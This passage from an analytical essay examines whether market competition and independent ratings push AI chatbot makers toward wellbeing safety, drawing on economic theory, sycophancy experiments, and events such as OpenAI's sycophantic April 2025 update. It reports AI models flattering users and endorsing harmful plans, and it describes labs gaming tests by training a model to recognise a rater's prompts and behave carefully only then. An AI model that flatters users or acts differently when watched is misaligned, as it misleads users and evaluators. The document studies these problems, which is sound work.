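Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that if sellers normally pay for certification, buyers can infer something bad about a seller who doesn't. If buyers pay instead, they can't infer anything from a missing certificate, and the certifier profits from keeping the market obscure because confused buyers need it more. But the inference from a missing certificate is valuable mainly when a rater can't test products without the seller's help. For tests that anyone can run on a chatbot, it seems better for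 raters not to take the labs' money.

### Whether more raters help

Lizzeri's model suggests that more raters are better, while Bolton and colleagues' model suggests the opposite. In the second model, two honest credit agencies serve investors worse than one honest agency, because a company with two reports has more chances to find a good one and hide the other. Two honest agencies still serve investors better than one dishonest agency. Lizzeri assumes that certifiers commit to a disclosure rule in advance, while Bolton and colleagues assume that credit agencies make no such commitment and that some investors are gullible.

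The most important factor is who decides which results the public sees. If the lab picks the best result from the three raters in the example above, the published score rises to 77.5. If all three publish, their average centers on 70, and its typical error falls from 10 points to about 6. Bolton and colleagues likewise find that requiring companies to buy and publish both ratings gives the best outcome that the agencies' information allows.

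Several independent raters could therefore work well for chatbots, provided they test every major model and publish all the results. Labs would still quote their best score in advertisements, so someone would have to put the scores side by side.

### Effort on what the test leaves out

An honest rater can still make products worse, because it can reward only what it tests. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard analysis of this problem, uses the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the test. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test.

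In their model, a builder renovating a house divides her attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over details, which the owner can't. She is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and on a fixed wage she doesn't mind how she divides it, so she follows the owner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads her to put all her hours into speed, because only those hours earn extra. If the job is worthless without any care over details, the owner does best to offer no bonus.

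In less extreme cases, the best bonus depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other. If the measure contains no random error, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *kB*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds are worth 1 and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If *k* is 1, it is zero. If *k* is negative, because work on the measured task makes the other task easier, the best bonus is more than 1.

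A lab faces a similar choice. Suppose a user's benefit is √*t* + √*u*, where *t* is the lab's effort on tested behaviour, such as replies in simulated crises, and *u* is its effort on untested behaviour, such as preventing dependence. The square roots mean the first units of effort do the most good. A lab with ten units of effort helps users most by putting five into each, which gives a benefit of 2√5 ≈ 4.47. If only the test score attracts customers, the lab puts all ten into tested behaviour, and the benefit falls to √10 ≈ 3.16.

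Whether the rating helps users then depends on what the lab was doing before. Users of a lab that made no effort go from 0 to 3.16. Users of a lab that had voluntarily put 3 into each end up worse off, going from 2√3 ≈ 3.46 to 3.16, even though their lab now puts in ten units instead of six and scores much better. The rating was also supposed to help the careful lab stand out, but it has made the two labs identical.

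The careful lab could avoid most of the damage by leaving its 3 units on untested behaviour and putting only 7 into the test, which gives √7 + √3 ≈ 4.38. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests two ways it might protect those 3 units. Employers can give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so a lab could have a separate team work on user dependence and not judge that team by the rating. Employers can also weaken the rewards for whatever competes with the unmeasured task, which at a lab could mean no longer paying product managers for longer conversations. Neither step helps much if the company cuts the separate team's budget because its work doesn't show up in any score.

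The distortion also grows with the rating's influence. If schools award contracts based on a score, labs have a strong reason to improve what it measures and neglect what it omits. The fourth condition requires buyers to choose by a rating, so meeting it makes the rating's omissions more harmful.

The example assumes that effort on the test does users some good. A lab could instead game the test, raising its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, which doesn't help users. It might train its model to recognise the rater's typical phrasing and reply with particular care only then. Saeedi and Shourideh call such effort window dressing and show that, under certain conditions, a rater can discourage it by lumping together either the highest or the lowest scores. The choice between the two depends on how much effort it takes to raise scores by gaming and on whether gaming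 makes scores more erratic. A rater is unlikely to know this in advance, so the result is hard to apply to a new test.

Tested and untested behaviour may also have a common cause. Suppose that half of every unit spent on the test also improves untested behaviour. The careful lab then starts at √3 + √4.5 ≈ 3.85, and spending all ten units on the test raises its total to √10 + √5 ≈ 5.40. Training a model to disagree kindly with a deluded user might also make it flatter people less about their business plans, but adding a filter that detects the word "suicide" and displays a helpline number would probably not improve untested behaviour.

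### What the theory predicts

If pass marks work as described, scores should bunch just above them. With a pass mark of 80, unusually many products should score 80 or 81 and unusually few should score 78 or 79, while the scores of products far below the mark should barely change. Researchers can check this wherever a rater keeps the underlying scores.

If labs shift effort towards the test, their scores should rise on the tested items but not on new items about the same problem, and harm to real users should fall by less than the scores suggest. Untested qualities may get worse, especially at firms that used to work on them voluntarily. A rater could check whether labs are focusing on the test by keeping some test conversations secret and comparing scores on those with scores on the published ones.

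When sellers pay raters, grades should be higher than those unpaid raters give the same products. The gap should be widest for complex products, for a rater's biggest customers, and where many buyers take grades at face value. It should be smaller for raters that must publish every result.

Ratings should bring real gains when the easiest way to score well also improves what the test leaves out. For example, if a car maker can pass a crash test only by building a stronger frame, that frame will also protect passengers in collisions that nobody tested.

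## Experiments on what chatbot users want

Theory can't settle the fourth condition (buyers choose by it), because it depends on people's tastes. If a lab makes its chatbot less flattering, customers might like it less. Most experiments on this question vary sycophancy, which researchers can increase or decrease with a few lines of instructions to a model. They can't vary crisis handling the same way, because no ethics board would let them give suicidal volunteers a bad reply.

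### Agreement or disapproval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested how often 11 leading models side with their users. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Forum members had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. When users described plainly harmful plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the plans 47% of the time.

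Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, registering their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a single reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

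The sycophantic replies strengthened people's belief that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and by 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

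Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to ask it about similar problems again. In one experiment, half the participants believed a human had written the reply. They rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but it swayed both groups about equally. A general reminder that chatbots are machines therefore seems unlikely to protect users.

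Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't fix sycophancy, because it brings users back even though it harms them. If people's stated intentions carry over to real use, a lab that makes its chatbot more critical will lose some users. But each participant tried only one kind of chatbot, and saying they would return to it didn't commit them to doing so.

### More flattery than usual

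*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found much less reason for concern. Its 1,500 participants each made ten of 30 possible decisions, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, or what tax a household owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after a short talk with an ordinary chatbot, or after a talk with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

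The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the points it raised supporting the user's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share rose to 77%. Yet the ordinary chatbot made people's choices less extreme. It narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth, compared with people who decided alone, and it reduced errors on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the narrower gap to the chatbot still mentioning things that people had overlooked, despite its sycophancy. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without any chatbot, so the additional flattery cancelled most of the benefit of the advice.

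After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. For a randomly chosen 1%, the answer determined which chatbot they got, so participants had some reason to answer honestly. Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2, so the effect of flattery can be compared with that of a better model.

| Outcome | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
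|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less on every measure, although the effect on their choice of chatbot could be due to chance. The newer model mattered about three times as much. In this experiment, a lab with a limited budget would therefore have gained more users by improving its model in general than by removing excess flattery.

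Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had not clearly risen since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to the amount of flattery users like best. However, companies' responses to models that turned out to be too sycophantic are more direct evidence of their motives.

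### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. In a 2025 preprint of their paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did, while their other chatbot did not. So they compared a normal amount of sycophancy with open disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount with an unusually large one. Both results can be true if people like a chatbot better as it goes from critical to fairly agreeable, but don't like it any better when it becomes even more agreeable.

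In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss questions such as the four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 4.41 with the ordinary version and 3.76 with the objective one. Participants also found the objective version less respectful and trusted it less. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one.

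These ratings had little to do with how reliable the versions were. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the most sycophantic one 9%. Participants were about as satisfied with the most sycophantic version as with the ordinary one, but they had discussed matters of opinion and probably had little chance to notice that it was unreliable. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment would also have missed differences as small as those Conlon and Schwardmann found.

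A lab could escape this trade-off if people dislike a candid chatbot's manner more than its candour. Naveed and Fain can't separate the two explanations, because their instructions changed tone and agreement together. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately in one experiment. Agreement significantly raised people's ratings of quality and their intention to return, but a warm, human-like style did not significantly raise either. This suggests that friendliness alone won't make criticism popular, but the experiment didn't test a chatbot that spent a few turns understanding the problem before offering criticism, as a good friend or therapist would.

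The subject of the conversation probably matters too, since a user's self-image is more involved in a question about a quarrel with a sister than in a tax estimate, where they mainly want the right number. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were keener to consult the chatbot on complex questions and those with a correct answer, and less keen on moral ones. The chatbot affected their choices about as much on moral tasks as on non-moral ones, which counts against the self-image explanation. But a moral task here meant something like dividing $3 with a stranger, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

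Conlon and Schwardmann attached a small real consequence to the choice of chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues only asked about intentions. These incentives explain less of the difference between their results than one might expect, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and those ratings had no consequences.

Conlon and Schwardmann included people who decided alone, so they could show that ordinary chatbot advice was better than none. Cheng and colleagues had no such group, so their experiments can't show whether asking a sycophantic chatbot about a quarrel leaves someone worse off than thinking it over alone. They do show that a less sycophantic chatbot would have led to more apologies, which is the relevant comparison for a buyer choosing between two products.

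### Choosing between styles

In a real market, people can try several chatbots before they settle on one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, imitated this with 500 people who wanted advice about a personal situation. Each talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

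The neutral chatbot was less agreeable than most commercial ones, because Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model to remove validating language from its replies. So the vote fits the pattern that people prefer ordinary agreeableness to a reduced level of it. But 45% of participants chose one of the other two styles. A company that wants to be everyone's default assistant would follow the majority, while a smaller lab could do well by serving a minority that prefers to hear objections.

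### Whether people can tell

Cheng and colleagues did not formally test whether participants could recognise sycophancy. Participants' comments suggest that many couldn't, since they often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who thought the reply more objective were also more influenced by it. Participants often took even neutral replies as approval.

People judge chatbots better when they can compare them. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants used one chatbot for three weeks, and their descriptions of how much it had validated or challenged them roughly matched what the researchers intended. When participants chose among three chatbots, those who preferred the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

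Some users test chatbots for sycophancy themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Users put the same question to Claude or Gemini, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or asked the question again with the opposite slant. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. People who write about chatbots on Reddit are probably more alert to sycophancy than most users, so these examples show that users can test for it but are weak evidence of how many do.

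An outside rater could run such tests for everyone, but the results would help only users who want to avoid flattery. Noshin and colleagues also found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming replies for comfort. Some of them might keep using a sycophantic chatbot even after seeing its poor score.

### Effects over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks to see whether users eventually turn against a chatbot that is bad for them, which a single conversation can't show. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic version found it more helpful throughout and felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to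 friends and family.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their contacts with other people than users of the neutral version, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with others, and their general mood was no better or worse. The drop in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned it only as an exploratory measure. If the drop is real, it weakens the case that competition will correct the problem, because users credit the chatbot for pleasant conversations but have little reason to blame it when they find time with friends slightly less satisfying.

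OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

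The clearest randomised result is that a change of design alone increased use by about 40%, from 4.35 minutes a day with the text version to 6.16 with the engaging voice. People spent 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. All these differences were about a tenth of a point or less on four- or five-point scales. They are also less certain than the result on time, because voice changed how long people talked, and adjusting for an effect of the treatment can distort the comparison.

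In this trial's best-known finding, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they had started. Participants were not assigned to heavy use, so the trial can't show that it caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship broke down during the trial, for example, might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out causes such as holidays or the season.

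Whether long use causes dependence matters for the fifth condition (the gain exceeds the cost). If it does, a lab can prevent dependence only by giving up engagement, and also revenue if it earns money from advertising. If loneliness instead leads people to talk to chatbots more, the lab could try to help them without shortening their conversations.

### What people say they would pay

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much people would pay for a model's style. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four models without knowing which was which, then make hypothetical bids of up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. Compared with the standard version, people bid $0.33 a week more for a model further trained on the pooled preferences of many users, and $0.43 more for one further trained on their own past ratings.

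This training also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher. The trained models led the standard one by 4 to 6 points out of 100. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, sycophancy contributed about 1 point of that lead, and more specific, concrete answers contributed about 2. If these associations are causal, a lab could drop the extra sycophancy and keep most of the models' appeal. The models were small by current standards, and nobody paid real money.

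People also seem reluctant to pay for AI for mental health and emotional support, where wellbeing safety matters most. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences for AI agents, people would pay a median of $2 a month for this support, compared with $8.99 for help at work. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to pay at all, but did not offer significantly more. A reputation for safety might therefore bring a lab more paying customers without allowing it to charge each of them more.

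*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on prices, from a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Microsoft's Copilot for 4%. The order was different for trust, where among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT and 66% placed it above Gemini.

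Among people who knew of Claude, 76% of users placed it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of non-users. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT, at 78% of users and 54% of non-users. Zou describes this as trust earned through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to start using it. Even if use does build trust, people may be generalising from qualities they can judge to ones they can't. Claude's strongest position was in coding, where it was the main assistant for a third of users. The assistant that did best on trust had 7% of the market.

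Zou also ran a choice experiment. Each participant chose six times between two invented subscriptions, or neither. The subscriptions varied in price and in whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether answers contained sponsored content, and whether the company trained its models on the conversations. The value of a feature is its effect on how attractive a subscription is, divided by the effect of one dollar:

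value of a feature = β(feature) / β(price).

Each extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a subscription, and a guarantee of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it. People therefore valued the guarantee at about $11 a month.

| Feature | Value per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
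| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

None of these features is a measure of wellbeing safety. Refusing sponsored answers comes closest, because a lab without advertising gains less from prolonging conversations. But people did not value this more for sensitive tasks, which suggests that they dislike advertisements as such and aren't thinking about vulnerable users. They did value avoiding human review more for sensitive tasks, at $15.24 compared with $9.45. This could put privacy in conflict with safety, because adult users would pay most to prevent human review, and a lab that has staff read conversations flagged for suicide risk would be doing exactly that kind of review.

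The dollar amounts probably overstate what people would spend, because they are hypothetical and Zou left out the answers of people who wanted neither subscription. More than 80% of participants said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for better privacy. Zou works for a commercial firm, Profound, and the participants came from an online panel. The ranking of the three features is more believable than the amounts.

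About 60% of participants did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more privacy tools, and knowing predicted behaviour better than concern did. People who know may differ in other ways, but the finding gives some hope that information about wellbeing safety would change behaviour too. Users probably know even less about wellbeing safety, though, because a company's record with suicidal users is much harder to look up than its training policy.

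### The missing experiment

There seems to be no choice experiment yet that measures what users would pay for wellbeing safety or a label for it. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. In it, 957 women at a hospital in the Chinese province of Hebei chose between hypothetical health chatbots and preferred one whose answers were 100% accurate. Accuracy matters for safety, but a chatbot can give accurate answers and still encourage dependence.

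The closest test of a wellbeing label is an experiment on privacy. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found that people who used a personalised AI service offered to pay more for a privacy label than it was worth to them in theory. The label guaranteed that their data would not leak, and the study warns that many real labels can't give such a strong signal. A wellbeing grade certainly couldn't, because it could at most tell a parent that one chatbot mishandles simulated crises less often than another.

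None of the experiments on sycophancy told participants which chatbot was better for them. They therefore don't show what people would choose if they knew, which a lab hoping to compete on wellbeing safety needs to find out. Researchers could test this by repeating the three-way choice of Ibrahim and colleagues, but first showing half the participants an independent wellbeing score for each chatbot. If 55% of those participants still chose the flattering chatbot, ratings would have little effect on adults who choose for themselves. Parents choosing for their children might respond differently, since they wouldn't have enjoyed the flattery themselves.

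## How AI companies and their customers have behaved

Since 2025, customers have reacted publicly to several changes in how chatbots treat them. Unlike people in experiments, they have subscriptions to cancel and habits to give up, so their reactions are better evidence on the fourth condition (buyers choose by it) than what people say they would do. But AI companies rarely change one feature at a time, and their rivals keep releasing new models, so each reaction has more than one possible explanation.

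### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing between several updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the company ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare what they do. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought it was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating people.

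OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good A/B results against a few testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. It released the update because of the A/B results, later called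 this "the wrong call", and promised to block future releases over behavioural problems, even if users in A/B tests like the model.

This is the closest thing to public evidence that a lab can raise engagement by making its chatbot more flattering. It isn't conclusive, because HH also handled memory and recent information differently, and users may have come back for that. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery did not make people more eager to use a chatbot again. Both findings could be right if flattery raises daily use only slightly, because an A/B test on a product with 500 million weekly users can detect much smaller effects than an experiment with 1,500 people.

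The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and no figures show that anyone left, so the quick withdrawal is weak evidence that customers punish flattery. The version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding, and it remained the default until August. The complaints therefore led OpenAI to remove flattery that was crude enough to joke about, but not the subtler kind. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Cases like these can't show how many would have fallen ill anyway.

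### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. People also resented losing the choice of model. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they describe a small and very committed group. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers roughly 57,000 posts, about a tenth of them mainly about users' rights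 and how companies govern AI.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not as a rational judgement about lost capability. Lai's posts only partly support this, because some users had ordinary reasons to dislike the new product. They had built their working methods around GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less creative.

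OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred the old one's style and warmth. It retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, which could be several hundred thousand people at ChatGPT's size. The figure probably understates how popular the old style was, since only subscribers could select GPT-4o and OpenAI had since made its newer models warmer. The company says feedback from the protesters, a small group of users, "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and so changed the product for everyone.

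A lab can therefore anger its users by replacing a warm model with a more careful one. It is impossible to say how much of the anger was about safety, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in almost every way.

### "Code orange"

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" at OpenAI. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems. Customers could now choose a personality for the chatbot, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations with it.

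Competition from Google could account for much of the pressure on OpenAI, even though it looks as if the company made its product safer, lost ground and backed down. Turley's message gives only his diagnosis. Google's Gemini assistant grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. In December, two weeks after Google released a widely praised model, Altman declared a more serious "code red". OpenAI's chief research officer told Bloomberg for *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company uses such alerts to focus staff on one topic, so the name alone doesn't show that customers were leaving.

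Usage figures fit the Google explanation better. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by the app analytics firm Apptopia, reports that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States had fallen for four consecutive months by February 2026. The decline began around November, when Google's new model came out. If people had been leaving because GPT-5 felt cold, it should have started in August or September. Turley may still have been right that the safer model held back growth.

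OpenAI made its chatbot's tone warmer in the same month that it released the update raising the chatbot's score on difficult mental-health conversations to 92%. This combination makes commercial sense because everyone notices the tone, while most people never encounter the crisis safeguards, so stricter ones annoy few customers. If this reasoning is right, competition puts much less pressure on crisis handling than on the parts of wellbeing safety that depend on tone, such as sycophancy and dependence.

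### Restraint as a selling point

In February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them. It argued that advertising would give it an incentive to prolong conversations. It also ran Super Bowl commercials in which a chatbot interrupts personal advice with a sales pitch.

Claude became more popular in the same weeks. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, reports that Claude ranked 124th in Apple's American App Store on 28 January and had risen about a hundred places by 22 February. But Anthropic also released a new model that month, and a Super Bowl commercial brings in downloads regardless of its message. Nobody seems to have asked the new users whether the lack of advertisements mattered to them.

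Anthropic also had much less advertising income to give up than OpenAI did when it made the promise. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the analyst Nate Elliott says that Claude has a solid business following but is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

Microsoft has tried to appeal to parents. In October 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced its plans for erotica, the head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, told CNN that he wanted to make an AI that people would trust their children to use. Sales of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, are poor evidence of whether this persuaded parents. Zou found that only 28% of Copilot's paying users had bought the subscription themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's, and that the other Copilot users had it through an employer or school. Parents also can't check Suleyman's statement, because it was about what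 he wanted to build.

### The switch to Claude in early 2026

Users switched assistants over a company's conduct at the end of February 2026, but the dispute was about military use. Anthropic had refused to let the American government use its models for all lawful purposes, because these could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI took over the Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, and users called for a boycott (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

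The response was immediate. On Saturday 28 February, nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app as on the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Lee gives these changes from one day to the next in the United States:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
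| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

The percentages make the movement look larger than it was. Lee doesn't say how many people normally uninstall ChatGPT each day, so four times as many could still be a tiny share of its users. Some of the weekend drop was probably routine, because people use ChatGPT for work and study. Daily users of its American app were down only 2% from the previous week, although visits to its website were down 17%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could grow very quickly by attracting a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

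Claude kept growing after that weekend. In March its daily users rose by 167%, according to Apptopia (2026), and its heaviest users spent 139 minutes a day in the app, up from 98 in February. By mid-year it had 245 million monthly users, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by The American Bazaar. There are no published figures on whether the people who arrived during the boycott stayed. Some may have gone back to ChatGPT, while others may have joined Claude for its coding or its new feature for importing history from another assistant.

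The boycott is much harder to see in ChatGPT's figures. Its share of daily US users had already fallen from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, an average of 2.5 points a month. In March it fell about 3 more points, to 38.7%. Most of the earlier loss went to Gemini, which doubled its share to 25%. Google had taken no public stand that would explain this gain, but it builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine. In June, ChatGPT's share rose for the first time in eleven months, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), even though it had slightly fewer daily users.

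The boycott does show that some customers will act on a company's conduct when they hear about it. They could learn what the two companies had done from a headline, without judging the quality of any replies. Wellbeing safety seldom offers such a simple contrast. The nearest equivalent was the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents in August 2025, which was widely covered and alleged far more serious harm to a user. Yet the number of daily ChatGPT users in the United States seems not to have begun falling until about November. One difference may be that the lawsuit accused one company without suggesting that another was safer, whereas in the Pentagon dispute Anthropic refused what OpenAI accepted.

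How easily people can switch is less clear. In a small survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that people routinely kept two or three assistants, and that 14 of 45 Claude users had switched to it as their main tool, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Apptopia, however, found that 86% of people use only one chatbot. The survey probably attracted enthusiasts, while Apptopia tracks apps and would miss someone who uses a second assistant at work or in a browser. Zou's figure is between the two, with 43% of users deliberately taking different tasks to different assistants. Most ordinary users could install a second chatbot in a minute, but they don't usually compare chatbots and would need a strong reason to start.

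People who moved to Claude because they admired Anthropic's stand didn't necessarily get a chatbot that handles crises better. In one set of simulated conversations with suicidal users, all four Claude models tested were among the quickest to stop recommending outside help after the user refused it, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026).

### What business customers mean by safety

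Anthropic is the obvious example of a company that profits from a reputation for safety. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), although far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes this lead largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers. Search Engine Land says Anthropic won these customers over as the "safer, more predictable" supplier.

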